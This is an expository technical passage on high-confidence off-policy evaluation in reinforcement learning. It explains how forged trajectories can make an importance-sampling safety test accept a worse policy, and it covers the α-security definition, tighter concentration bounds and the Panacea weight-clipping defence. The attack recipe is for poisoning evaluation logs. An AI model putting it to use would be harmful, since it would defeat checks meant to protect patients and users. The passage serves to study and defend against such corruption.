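The evaluation policy in the ten-step example succeeds 20% of the time, against 30% for the behavior policy, so the test should reject it. If the test uses WIS, adding three invented trajectories to the 1,500 real ones is enough to make it pass. If the test uses IS with Hoeffding's inequality, it takes 50. Ozisik and Thomas found an even wider gap in their experiments, where WIS failed after one added trajectory and IS after 49. The difference comes almost entirely from how loose the lower bound for IS is, so IS is less robust than these counts suggest.

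### The attacker

The analysis assumes an attacker who can add $k$ fabricated trajectories to the test data. The attacker knows everything the test uses: both policies, the threshold, the weight formula, the concentration inequality, $\delta$ and the complete log. The fabricated trajectories only have to consist of actions the behavior policy could have taken and have a return between 0 and 1.

An attacker could try to get a bad policy accepted or a good one rejected. Ozisik and Thomas study only the first case, because rejecting a good policy just leaves the old one in place. Getting a good policy rejected is about as easy. In the example, three fabricated failures with ten A's make WIS reject the policy worth 0.40. That's a loss if the old policy treats patients poorly, but it doesn't violate the safety guarantee.

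For both IS and WIS, the lower bound increases with the added trajectory's return and, when that return is 1, with its weight. The best attack therefore adds $k$ copies of one trajectory with a return of 1 and the largest possible weight, $i^*$. The attacker constructs this trajectory by finding the state and action with the highest ratio between the two policies and repeating that pair at every step. In the example, this gives ten A's and a success, with $i^* \approx 110$.

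In other problems the recipe can produce an episode that could never occur, such as a patient whose condition stays exactly the same all day. A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper suggested that a model of the environment might help detect such episodes because they contradict the rest of the log. Ozisik and Thomas accept that domain knowledge may help. But the people running the test don't know exactly how the environment responds, so they can't always tell which episodes are impossible.

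### The definition of α-security

Let $D$ be the clean log and $m(D,k)$ the log after an attack $m$ has added $k$ trajectories. Let $\varphi(\pi_e, D, J)$ be true when the test accepts $\pi_e$ at threshold $J$. Suppose that $\pi_e$ really is worse than $\pi_b$, that coverage holds, and that on clean data the test accepts $\pi_e$ with probability below $\delta$. The test is *α-secure* if, for every attack $m$,

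$$\Pr\big(\varphi(\pi_e, m(D,k), J(\pi_b)+\alpha)=\text{True}\big) < \delta.$$

So $\alpha$ is how much one would have to raise the threshold to make up for the corruption, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a more robust test. Every test is secure with an infinite $\alpha$, because it then accepts nothing, so the informative value is the smallest $\alpha$ that makes the test secure for given policies, $n$, $k$ and $\delta$.

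WIS doesn't fit this definition, because nobody has shown that its clean test keeps the error rate below $\delta$. Ozisik and Thomas therefore call a test *quasi-α-secure* if, for every attack,

$$\Pr\big(\varphi(\pi_e, m(D,k), J(\pi_b)+\alpha)=\text{True}\big) \le \Pr\big(\varphi(\pi_e, D, J(\pi_b))=\text{True}\big).$$

The attacked test at the raised threshold must be no more likely to pass a policy than the clean test at the original threshold. If the clean test is sound, the right-hand side is below $\delta$ and the test is α-secure. If it isn't, corruption still doesn't increase the error rate.

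Both definitions cover all attacks, but to show that either one holds, it is enough to know the most that any attack can raise the lower bound. Suppose no attack can raise it by more than $\alpha$ on any log. Then whenever the bound from an attacked log reaches $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$, the bound from the clean log must already reach $J(\pi_b)$. The attacked bound therefore reaches $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$ no more often than the clean bound reaches $J(\pi_b)$.

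### How far the lower bound can rise

For IS, the clean lower bound is the average weighted return minus $i^*\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. After the attack it becomes

$$\frac{n\,\mathrm{IS} + k\,i^*}{n+k} - i^*\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}.$$

Subtracting the clean bound from this gives the rise:

$$i^*\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}\right)+\frac{k}{n+k}\,(i^*-\mathrm{IS}).$$

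The first term is there because the log has become longer, which shrinks Hoeffding's margin. The second is the pull of the forged trajectories on the average. The rise is largest when the clean estimate is 0, so the worst case is

$$\alpha'_{\mathrm{IS}} = i^*\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k}{n+k}\right).$$

In the example, one forged trajectory gives $\alpha' \approx 0.074$, nearly all of it from the average. Ten forged trajectories give 0.74. The test would need a threshold of 1.04 to be secure against ten by this formula, and no policy can achieve that.

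For WIS, with total weight $W$ and $b=1$ in Hoeffding's formula, the rise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k\,i^*}{W+k\,i^*}\,(1-\mathrm{WIS}).$$

The worst log for this formula is one where every trajectory failed and the weights are as small as possible. Ozisik and Thomas set all of them to zero except one, which has the smallest possible weight, $i_{\min}$:

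$$\alpha'_{\mathrm{WIS}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k\,i^*}{i_{\min}+k\,i^*}.$$

In the example, $i_{\min}$ is $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0001, and a single forged trajectory gives $\alpha' \approx 1.00001$. In a typical log, where the weights sum to about 1,500, that trajectory raises the bound by only 0.055. The formula gives roughly 1 for any number $k$ of forged trajectories, so it can't be used to distinguish one from fifty.

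A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked whether an $\alpha$ of 1 or more is useful when performance can't exceed 1. For WIS it isn't, because the lower bound can never reach such a threshold and the test rejects every policy. $\alpha'$ is only an upper limit on the damage, maximized over logs that may never occur, so a large value doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, although Ozisik and Thomas take values above 1 as a sign that an attacker can make the worst possible policy look like the best. Proving that an attack will succeed requires computing the bound on realistic logs.

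The next table does this for the running example, starting from a clean estimate of 0.20 and a total weight of 1,500. The policy passes if the estimate reaches 0.30.

| Forged trajectories added | Lower bound, IS | Lower bound, WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.27 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −3.20 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −3.13 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −3.05 | 0.31 |
| 10 | −2.54 | 0.51 |
| 25 | −1.45 | 0.69 |
| 49 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

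Real logs vary around these values. The guarantee fails if the bad policy passes more than 5% of the time, so slightly fewer forged trajectories are enough to break it. The policy passes in roughly 20% of logs with two forged trajectories under WIS, and in roughly 15% with 49 under IS.

Ozisik and Thomas suggest preferring candidate policies with a lower $\alpha'$. For IS this favors policies close to the old one. A policy that takes A with probability 0.6 has a largest weight of only $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$, and one forged trajectory gives an $\alpha'$ of 0.004. This policy is also bad, with a performance of 0.27. Although it starts closer to the threshold, passing it under WIS takes 24 forged trajectories instead of three.

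### Experiments in a grid-world and a diabetes simulator

Ozisik and Thomas tested the attack on two problems. In the first, a program crosses a three-by-three grid from the top-left to the bottom-right corner and gets a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by the time taken.

The second uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Before each meal, an insulin pump calculates a dose from two settings, CR and CF. A policy is a pair of triangular probability distributions, one for each setting, and the return is lower the further blood sugar is from its ideal level. Each trajectory is a single draw of the two settings with its return, so the weight is one ratio of probabilities rather than a product over many steps, but it can still be large.

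For each problem they used two policies. *Security Analysis of Safe & Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a poster by Ozisik and Thomas on the same work, states that these were picked at random. They ran each policy 10,000 times to find its true performance. They then collected 1,500 trajectories from the behavior policy, added $k$ copies of the worst trajectory, and computed the lower bound. They repeated this 750 times.

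| | Grid-world | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy's performance | 0.797 | 0.218 |
| Evaluation policy's performance | 0.728 | 0.145 |
| Added trajectories needed, WIS | 1 | 1 |
| Added trajectories needed, IS | 49 | 49 |

The change was abrupt. The bad policy passed in about 0% of trials below these counts and in about 100% from there on.

The WIS result follows from the share of the total weight that one trajectory can have. If the clean estimate is near the true value, the forged trajectory needs about 12% of the total weight to pass the bad diabetes policy and about 37% to pass the bad grid-world policy. In the running example, the required share is 16%, but one trajectory with a weight of 110 has only 7%, so it takes three forged trajectories, while one is enough in the 20-step version.

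Ozisik and Thomas point out that 49 trajectories are just 3.2% of the enlarged log. They compare this to a morning's data from an insulin pump with the wrong settings, or to the records of a self-driving car whose sensors fail in severe weather.

### Where the number 49 comes from

It's odd that two such different problems both give exactly 49. The reason is that the count hardly depends on the problem. In the formula for the attacked IS bound, everything except the clean data is multiplied by $i^*$. If $i^*$ is very large, the clean data hardly matter, and the bound turns positive once

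$$\frac{k}{n+k} > \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k > \sqrt{\frac{(n+k)\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

With $n = 1{,}500$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 48.15 for $k=48$ and 48.17 for $k=49$, so the minimum is 49 forged trajectories. With $\delta = 0.01$, which Ozisik and Thomas also call typical, the minimum would be 60.

This condition doesn't include either policy's performance. It also doesn't include the threshold, because a very large $i^*$ takes the bound from far below 0 to far above 1 in one step. In one of the two problems, Ozisik and Thomas plotted bounds of around $10^{29}$ for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. The running example needs 50 corrupted trajectories instead of 49 only because its largest weight is small. If that weight were above about 200, 49 would be enough.

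So the figure of 49 trajectories mostly reflects how far below zero the IS bound starts. In the example, even a policy that always succeeds would need 39 forged successes to pass, while the bad policy would need 50. In the 20-step version, a perfect policy and one that always fails would both typically need 49. A test like this resists corruption because it accepts almost nothing. Ozisik and Thomas warn against concluding from their results that IS is less sensitive than WIS. *CSPI-MT* (2024), a paper on safe policy improvement, similarly criticizes existing methods because their overly strict safety checks mean they seldom identify policies better than the old one.

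A tighter bound removes most of the apparent protection. With a t-test on the IS-weighted returns in the example, about six forged trajectories are enough for the bad policy to pass. Two or three would be enough if the forged trajectories didn't also inflate the standard error.

The number of forged trajectories needed to fool the IS test grows only with the square root of $n$, so the required share shrinks as the log grows. With 100,000 clean trajectories and a very large $i^*$, 388 forged ones (0.4%) are enough. If an attacker controls 1% of the log, the IS test fails once the log has about 15,000 trajectories. With WIS, the required share in the example stays roughly constant, at 0.2% for 1,500 trajectories and 0.15% for 15,000.

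### Attacks and accidents

Most bad records are probably accidents. The definition of α-security covers them because it applies to every way of adding $k$ trajectories, including by accident. In *Research Statement*, Ozisik gives this as the reason for studying an attacker. In *Concentration Inequalities in the Wild*, Ozisik (2021) describes corruption more generally as the insertion of non-random samples. The proof is the same whether a forger or a broken sensor produced them.

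Real errors often change existing trajectories instead of adding new ones. Ozisik and Thomas treat a change as a removal followed by an addition, but their formulas cover only the addition. Removing the right trajectories also helps the attacker. In the example, replacing 49 failures with forged successes is enough under IS, whereas adding them took 50. Under WIS, the bad policy can pass without any forged actions. If a log contains two failures with ten A's and a clerk records both as successes, the lower bound becomes 0.315 and the policy passes. About a third of logs contain at least two such failures.

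Errors in the probabilities used to compute weights can do more damage than the attacker. The formulas assume that no weight exceeds $i^*$, which holds if the test computes weights from the correct policies. But if one behavior probability is logged as 0.05 instead of 0.5, a trajectory with ten A's gets a weight of 1,100. If that trajectory succeeded, the error raises the WIS bound to about 0.49.

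A test that withstands the attacker also withstands accidents that add the same number of trajectories, but a test that fails against the attacker may still work well despite ordinary errors. One reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper objected that it's hard to know how much worse the worst case is than realistic problems, and therefore whether protecting against it is worth the effort.

Suppose that 1% of all outcomes in the running example are recorded wrongly, at random, with successes logged as failures and failures as successes. The log then contains about 15 errors, five times as many as the attacker needs under WIS, but the expected estimate moves only from 0.200 to 0.206. Random errors mostly fall on trajectories with almost no weight, and many of the others cancel out.

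This reassurance applies only to errors that are independent of the weights and the returns. A pump with the wrong settings produces many similar errors. A database that fills empty fields with the first option on each list could turn a blank record into ten A's and a success, which is the trajectory the attacker would choose. Ozisik's research statement mentions average-case analysis as possible future work. That analysis would need a model of how errors arise in a particular hospital or company, whereas worst-case analysis needs only an upper limit on $k$. Another reviewer noted that even this limit can be hard to justify. Some remedies depend on it, including Panacea, Ozisik and Thomas's algorithm, which caps the weights.

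### Other tests and the choice of the candidate

The formulas apply to Hoeffding's inequality combined with IS or WIS, and to the per-decision versions when the only reward comes at the end. Ozisik and Thomas say that the analysis extends to other inequalities, such as Azuma's and Bernstein's, and that the definition of α-security works for high-confidence methods without importance sampling. They calculated results only for the two Hoeffding tests.

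Several reviewers found this scope narrow, and the meta-reviewer recommended accepting Ozisik and Thomas's paper but asked them to explain the scope better. One reviewer questioned the choice of Hoeffding's inequality, given that IS weights can get very large and WIS is biased. Another pointed to algorithms that offer similar guarantees without a separate safety test, and guessed that they aren't robust at all. α-security in its present form doesn't cover those algorithms. It also doesn't measure attacks that slightly alter the records without changing the number of trajectories. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* that such attacks can cause large errors in many off-policy evaluation methods.

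The analysis also starts after the learning algorithm has chosen its candidate. The attacker can change the test set but not the training set, and the definition assumes that the candidate is bad. One reviewer found it odd to leave out attacks on the choice of candidate. Ozisik and Thomas answer that corrupted training data can make bad candidates more frequent but can't change the probability that a given bad candidate passes. This is correct as long as the test set is clean.

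But both sets normally come from the same log, so whatever corrupts one is likely to corrupt the other. Suppose forged successes with ten A's end up in both. The learning algorithm then sees evidence that A works well and is more likely to propose a policy that favors A. That policy gives the forged trajectories in the test set their largest weights. The corruption therefore makes the algorithm more likely to propose a bad policy, and one that the corrupted test is likely to accept. α-security still limits the effect on the test if $\alpha$ is large enough for the chosen candidate, but it doesn't estimate how often a bad policy is both proposed and accepted.

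Other researchers have studied the learning step separately. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the expected total reward of the learned policy when an attacker may have made a limited number of changes to its training data. It also certifies individual decisions by showing that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy would choose the same action in a given state whether it learned from the clean data or from any data set the attacker could have produced.

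## Clipping the importance weights

Clipping replaces every importance weight larger than a chosen number $c$ with $c$. This limits how much any one trajectory can count, so an attacker needs many forged trajectories to do what one or two can do without clipping. Researchers first used clipping to reduce the variance of estimates, and Ozisik and Thomas later turned it into a defense against corrupted data. However, it also reduces the influence of genuine trajectories with large weights, which carry most of the information about the new policy.

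Clipping is safe on clean data for a simple reason. If $X$ is a weighted return, $\min(X,c)$ is never larger than $X$, so its expected value can't be larger either:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(X,c)] \le \mathbb{E}[X] = J(\pi_e).$$

A lower bound on the clipped mean that holds with probability $1-\delta$ is therefore also a lower bound on $J(\pi_e)$ with at least that probability. In the ten-step example, clipping at 10 lowers the bad policy's expected IS estimate from 0.20 to 0.16, so the estimate errs on the side of caution.

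When the analyst clips the weights instead of the weighted returns, the argument also requires that returns are never negative. If a disastrous trajectory had a return of −1, clipping its weight would shrink its negative contribution and raise the estimate. Scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 avoids this.

The argument fails for WIS, because clipping lowers the denominator as well as the numerator. In the example, clipping the weights at 10 raises the WIS estimate of the bad policy from 0.20 to about 0.22. As $c$ falls toward zero, all the weights become equal and WIS approaches the plain average return in the log, about 0.30, which is the performance of the behavior policy.

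### The truncated bound

The inequality that Thomas and colleagues developed in 2015 clips the weighted returns first and then bounds the mean of what is left. Thomas calls it the CUT inequality in his dissertation. Let $X_1,\ldots,X_n$ be independent, non-negative random variables with mean $\mu$, fix a limit $c > 0$ in advance, and let $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

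$$\mu \;\ge\; \bar Y \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2 s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s_Y^2$ are the sample mean and sample variance of the clipped values. The general theorem allows a different limit for each trajectory, which helps when several behavior policies produced the log.

The proof divides the clipped values by $c$, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and applies an inequality that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009. Multiplying by $c$ again gives a lower bound on the clipped mean, which is also a lower bound on $\mu$. Maurer and Pontil's inequality is known as the empirical Bernstein inequality. For unclipped values between 0 and $b$, it has the same form:

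$$\mu \;\ge\; \bar X - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2 s_X^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to $b/\sqrt n$, whereas this bound divides $b$ by $n-1$, and its slower-shrinking term depends on the variance of the data. This helps a lot, but $b$ can be so large that dividing it by $n-1$ isn't enough.

Anderson's inequality, from 1969, doesn't need $b$ at all. It sorts the values so that $z_1 \le \ldots \le z_n$, sets $z_0 = 0$, and gives

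$$\mu \;\ge\; z_n - \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\,\min\left\{1,\; \frac{i}{n}+\varepsilon_n\right\}, \qquad \varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true share of values below a point exceeds the observed share by at most $\varepsilon_n$, for all points at once. Anderson's formula computes the lowest mean compatible with this bound. The bound requires all the values to come from the same distribution, so a single behavior policy must have produced the log.

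Thomas and colleagues compared the four inequalities on their 100,000 mountain-car trajectories, where the average weighted return was 0.191.

| Inequality | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated bound | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Only the first two bounds are usable, because they don't depend on the largest possible weighted return. The empirical Bernstein bound is about 45 times closer to zero than Hoeffding's, but both are negative. Performance can't be negative, so neither bound gives any information about the policy.

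The next table gives typical bounds for the running example, where the threshold is 0.30. The bad policy is worth 0.20, the good one is worth 0.40, and the one in the last column always succeeds. All three have the same action probabilities. The truncated bounds assume the best limit in each case and leave out a twentieth of the log, for a reason explained below.

| Inequality | Bad policy | Good policy | Always succeeds |
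|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −3.27 | −3.07 | −2.47 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −0.56 | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| Anderson | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Truncated bound | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The good policy still fails because 1,500 trajectories are too few. With the truncated bound, a typical log would need around 13,000 trajectories for the policy to pass, compared with the 1.8 million needed under Hoeffding's inequality.

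Thomas and colleagues also tested the bound on a simulator trained on data from the advertising company's website. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory and the new one 0.086. With two million trajectories, the truncated lower bound was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement, and with five million it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never exceeded −22.

### Anderson's bound ignores the largest values

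Thomas and colleagues attribute Anderson's good result on the mountain car to its use of the largest observed value in place of the largest possible one. But the formula hardly uses the largest observed value either. Since $z_n$ is the sum of all the gaps $z_{i+1}-z_i$, one can rewrite the bound as

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\,\max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{i}{n}-\varepsilon_n\right\}.$$

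The terms for the top $\varepsilon_n$ share of the values are zero. That share is 3.5% in the running example, so increasing any of the 52 largest weighted returns would not change the bound.

This gives Anderson's bound some resistance to corruption, although it wasn't designed for that. Fifteen forged successes with ten A's raise the bad policy's bound from 0.04 to only about 0.05. The policy passes with about 56 forged successes, slightly more than the 50 needed under Hoeffding's inequality. Unlike Hoeffding's test, Anderson's can also accept a very good policy. The protection ends abruptly once the forged trajectories exceed the share that the bound ignores. It also depends on the clean data. If they already contained 52 very large values, a single forged one would have its full effect.

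Statisticians have since shown that Anderson's inequality is a better default than Hoeffding's. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) proves that, for independent values from one distribution, Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) derives a bound that is never looser than either, but it takes more computation. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, first released in 2020, reports that a method of this type took over 11 minutes on 300 values, while its own method took under half a second. Anderson's bound is still a benchmark for new work, and *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) uses it to guide a computer search for new bounds.

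### Choosing the limit from data that may be corrupted

The truncated bound is valid for any limit $c$, but it is useful only when $c$ is chosen well. A large $c$ loosens the bound in the same way a large $b$ does, and a small $c$ lowers the mean too much. On the mountain-car data, the best $c$ was around 100. Setting $c$ to its largest possible value would have given the empirical Bernstein bound of −129,703.

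The theorem requires a limit that doesn't depend on the data used for the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside a twentieth of the trajectories, use them to predict the bound for each possible $c$, and take the $c$ with the highest prediction:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c\,\ge\,1}\left[\bar Y_{\text{pre}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n_{\text{post}}-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2 s_{\text{pre}}^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{post}}}}\,\right].$$

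Here $\bar Y_{\text{pre}}$ and $s_{\text{pre}}^2$ are the mean and variance of the clipped values in the small set, and $n_{\text{post}}$ is the number of trajectories in the rest, which are used to compute the bound. In their companion paper, they compare this with an earlier clipping method by Léon Bottou and colleagues, and say that their own method discards no data and chooses the limit in a more principled way. But they also call their scheme "ad hoc" and suggest that a better one would adapt the size of the small set.

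In the running example, on average less than one of the 75 trajectories in the small set has nine or ten A's, so the choice of $c$ is noisy even on clean data. It is also easy to corrupt, since two forged successes among the 75 are enough to prevent any clipping, though one is not quite enough. With two, raising $c$ by 1 raises the predicted mean by 0.027 and the two penalties by only 0.018 in total, so the prediction keeps rising until $c$ reaches 110, the largest possible weight.

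If the other 1,425 trajectories are clean, the bad choice of $c$ loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The good policy's bound would drop from 0.16 to about −0.47. If the same source of corruption reaches both sets, the bad choice also makes it easier for the bad policy to pass. With $c$ at 110, passing it takes 23 forged successes among the trajectories used for the bound, compared with about 65 when $c$ is fixed at 7, which is about the best limit for the good policy. An analyst could avoid the bad choice by setting $c$ from the two policies alone, before looking at any returns.

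### Panacea's limit for IS

In Panacea, an algorithm by Ozisik and Thomas, the user specifies the number $k$ of corrupted trajectories to guard against and the largest tolerable increase $\alpha$ in the lower bound. Panacea computes the clipping limit $c$ from these two values, without using the returns. It then replaces every weight above $c$ with $c$ and runs the usual test with Hoeffding's inequality.

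For IS, the formula follows from the largest rise that an attack can cause. Without clipping, that rise is proportional to the largest possible weight, $i^*$. After clipping, no weight exceeds $c$, so $c$ takes the place of $i^*$, and solving for $c$ gives

$$c_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\dfrac{k}{n+k}}.$$

The difference between the square roots is usually tiny, so $c$ is roughly $\alpha$ divided by the corrupted fraction of the log. If 1% of the log may be corrupt and the user tolerates a rise of $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit $c$ is about 10.

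A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked what happens if the attacker knows about Panacea. The best attack stays the same, because the lower bound still never falls when a forged trajectory's weight or return increases. Clipping also limits the damage from a wrongly logged probability, because Panacea reduces any resulting weight above $c$ to $c$.

In the running example, $k=15$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ give

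$$c = \frac{0.1}{0.0316-0.0314+0.0099} \approx 9.9.$$

Fifteen forged successes then raise the bad policy's bound from −0.16 to −0.06. The increase is at most 0.1, and the policy still fails the safety test by a wide margin.

But good policies can fail the test too. The guarantee requires comparing the bound with $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$, which is 0.40. For a policy with the same action probabilities that always earns a return of 1, clipping lowers the expected estimate from 1 to 0.73. Hoeffding's margin is now $9.9\times 0.0316\approx 0.31$, so the lower bound is about 0.42. That is only slightly above 0.40, and because the estimate varies between logs, even this perfect policy would fail in about a third of them. If success doesn't depend on the actions, a policy has to succeed about 98% of the time to pass in a typical log.

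Setting $\alpha$ to 0.07 would help somewhat by lowering the limit to about 6.9 and the threshold to 0.37. A policy would then pass in a typical log if it succeeds about 84% of the time. A tighter inequality would also help. With the limit still at 9.9, the empirical Bernstein inequality would give the perfect policy a bound of about 0.55. But the formula above is for Hoeffding's inequality, so using the Bernstein bound would first require working out how far an attack can move it.

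### The experiments use a lower threshold than the guarantee

Ozisik and Thomas tested Panacea on the same grid-world and diabetes problems as the unprotected tests. They gave Panacea the true value of $k$ each time and added up to 150 forged trajectories to the log of 1,500. The table shows how many forged trajectories it took for the average lower bound to reach the behavior policy's performance.

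| Estimator and $\alpha$ | Diabetes | Grid-world |
|---|---|---|
| IS, no clipping | 49 | 49 |
| IS, $\alpha = 5$ | 49 | 50 |
| IS, $\alpha = 1$ | 53 | 55 |
| IS, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 59 | 68 |
| IS, $\alpha = 0.1$ | never | never |
| WIS, no clipping | 1 | 1 |
| WIS, $\alpha = 1$ | 1 | never |
| WIS, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 65 | never |
| WIS, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 65 | never |

These counts don't test the guarantee, because the experiments compare the attacked bound with $J(\pi_b)$, while the definition of α-security compares it with $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$. In the diabetes problem with $\alpha=0.5$, the guarantee applies to a threshold of 0.718, and the 59 forged trajectories raised the bound only to 0.218. In the grid-world, the threshold would be 1.297, which no policy can reach.

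Keeping the original threshold, as the experiments do, makes the test more practical, but a bad policy may then pass more often than $\delta$ allows. The attack still can't raise the bound by more than $\alpha$, which is why the IS test with $\alpha=0.1$ withstood it. The evaluation policies were worse than the behavior policies by about 0.07, and Hoeffding's margin kept the clean bound well below the true performance, so a rise of at most 0.1 wasn't enough for them to pass.

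The counts for IS with $\alpha=0.5$ are close to what the formulas give. If clipping didn't change the clean estimate of 0.145 in the diabetes problem, the bound would reach the threshold at 58 forged trajectories, and the paper reports 59. Ozisik and Thomas's poster lists 59 for the grid-world and 68 for diabetes, which appears to be a mix-up.

### Panacea's limit for WIS

For WIS, Ozisik and Thomas derive a different limit. It depends on the smallest possible weight, $i_{\min}$:

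$$c_{\mathrm{WIS}} = \frac{i_{\min}\,(\alpha - d)}{k\,(1-\alpha+d)}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}.$$

The results for WIS look much better than those for IS, since the number of forged trajectories needed in the diabetes problem rises from 1 to 65. But the formula has a serious problem, because it can make $c$ smaller than $i_{\min}$. Since $d$ is tiny, $c$ is approximately $i_{\min}$ times $\alpha/(k(1-\alpha))$, so this happens whenever $\alpha$ is below $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.5 with one corrupted trajectory and about 0.94 with 15.

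A limit below the smallest possible weight clips every weight to the same value. The weights then cancel, so WIS equals the average return in the log. In the running example with $k = 15$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the limit is about 0.0000008, while the smallest weight is about 0.0001. The lower bound is about 0.27 for every evaluation policy, whether harmful or perfect, because the estimate no longer depends on that policy.

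The published results fit this explanation. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.5 did not change the count of 65, as expected if the weights were all equal in both cases. A plain average of the diabetes returns starts at 0.218, and it would take about 62 forged successes to raise the lower bound to that value. In the grid-world the average starts at 0.797, so returns of 1 can't raise it much, and 150 of them aren't enough. The WIS version of Panacea resists the attack in these settings because it no longer evaluates the new policy.

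The guarantee for WIS can also fail when $\alpha$ is small. Its derivation assumes that the total weight of the clean log is at least $i_{\min}$, but after clipping the total can be as low as $nc$, which may be less than $i_{\min}$. In the diabetes problem with $\alpha = 0.01$, 100 forged trajectories would raise the bound from about 0.19 to 0.24, which is above even the raised threshold of 0.228. The guarantee for IS isn't affected because it doesn't rely on this assumption.

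### Objections to Panacea

Panacea relies on the upper limit on $k$, which one reviewer found hard to justify because how realistic and tight it is can vary wildly between fields. Ozisik and Thomas agree that $k$ is hard to estimate in practice. They suggest using known error rates where well-known language or vision models process the data. But these error rates are averages, and the guarantee needs a limit that the corruption won't exceed. If the user in the running example allows for 15 corrupted trajectories and the log contains 30, the lower bound can rise by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

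Choosing $\alpha$ is also hard, because a large value raises the threshold and a small one clips away most of the data. Ozisik and Thomas recommend basing the choice on how much good and bad policies differ in the field. They add that the guarantee is meaningful when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and below the rise possible without clipping. Even in that range, very little may pass the test, as the running example shows.

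The same reviewer who questioned the limit on $k$ also doubted that Panacea would be useful in practice, because the clipping limit shrinks as $k$ grows. Its usefulness depends on whether the number of corrupt trajectories grows with the log. If $k$ stays at 15 while the log gets longer, the limit rises and eventually clips nothing. If 1% of the trajectories are always corrupt, the limit stays near 10 for $\alpha=0.1$. As the log grows, Hoeffding's margin then vanishes, but the loss from clipping remains. The good policy's expected estimate is 0.29, so the policy would fail even at the original threshold of 0.30. At the raised threshold, a policy would have to succeed at least 53% of the time to pass in a typical log, whatever the choice of $\alpha$.

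No replication or extension of Panacea seems to have appeared since 2020. In the nearest later work, a study of attacks, Lobo and colleagues call for more robust methods.

### What clipping removes from clean data

The figures above assume that success doesn't depend on the actions. Clipping does more damage when a policy's success depends on rare trajectories. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only if it contains nine or ten A's. The evaluation policy then succeeds 37.6% of the time, well above the 0.30 threshold. With the limit at 9.9, its expected IS estimate is only 0.11, and more data won't correct this.

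The loss also grows with the number of steps. The same limit reduces the expected estimate for a perfect policy to 0.73 with ten steps and to 0.40 with 20. In the 20-step problem, the lower bound from 1,500 trajectories would be about 0.09.

Recent experiments suggest that the exact clipping limit often matters little when each weight covers a single decision. *Beyond IPS* (2026) simulated advertising data and clipped the estimated weights at 10, 20 and 100. At each level of overlap between the policies, the average errors of the three settings differed by at most 0.52 percentage points. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that clipping at 50 had no effect when every logged action had a probability of at least 0.02, because no weight could then exceed 50. When the minimum probability was 0.005, clipping reduced the median error from 0.111 to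 0.090. It made almost no difference to a doubly robust estimator, which combines the weights with a model that predicts rewards. Neither result applies directly to products of many ratios, which vary much more, and both concern the accuracy of an estimate, not the safety of a lower bound.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, derived a formula for the limit that minimizes the mean squared error, whereas earlier methods tuned the limit on data. Their doubly robust estimator drops the weighted correction and relies on the reward model alone when the inverse of an action's logged probability exceeds the limit. Errors in the reward model can then make the estimate too high or too low, so the argument that clipping can only lower the mean no longer applies. They assume clean data and single decisions, and offer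 no guarantee against corruption.

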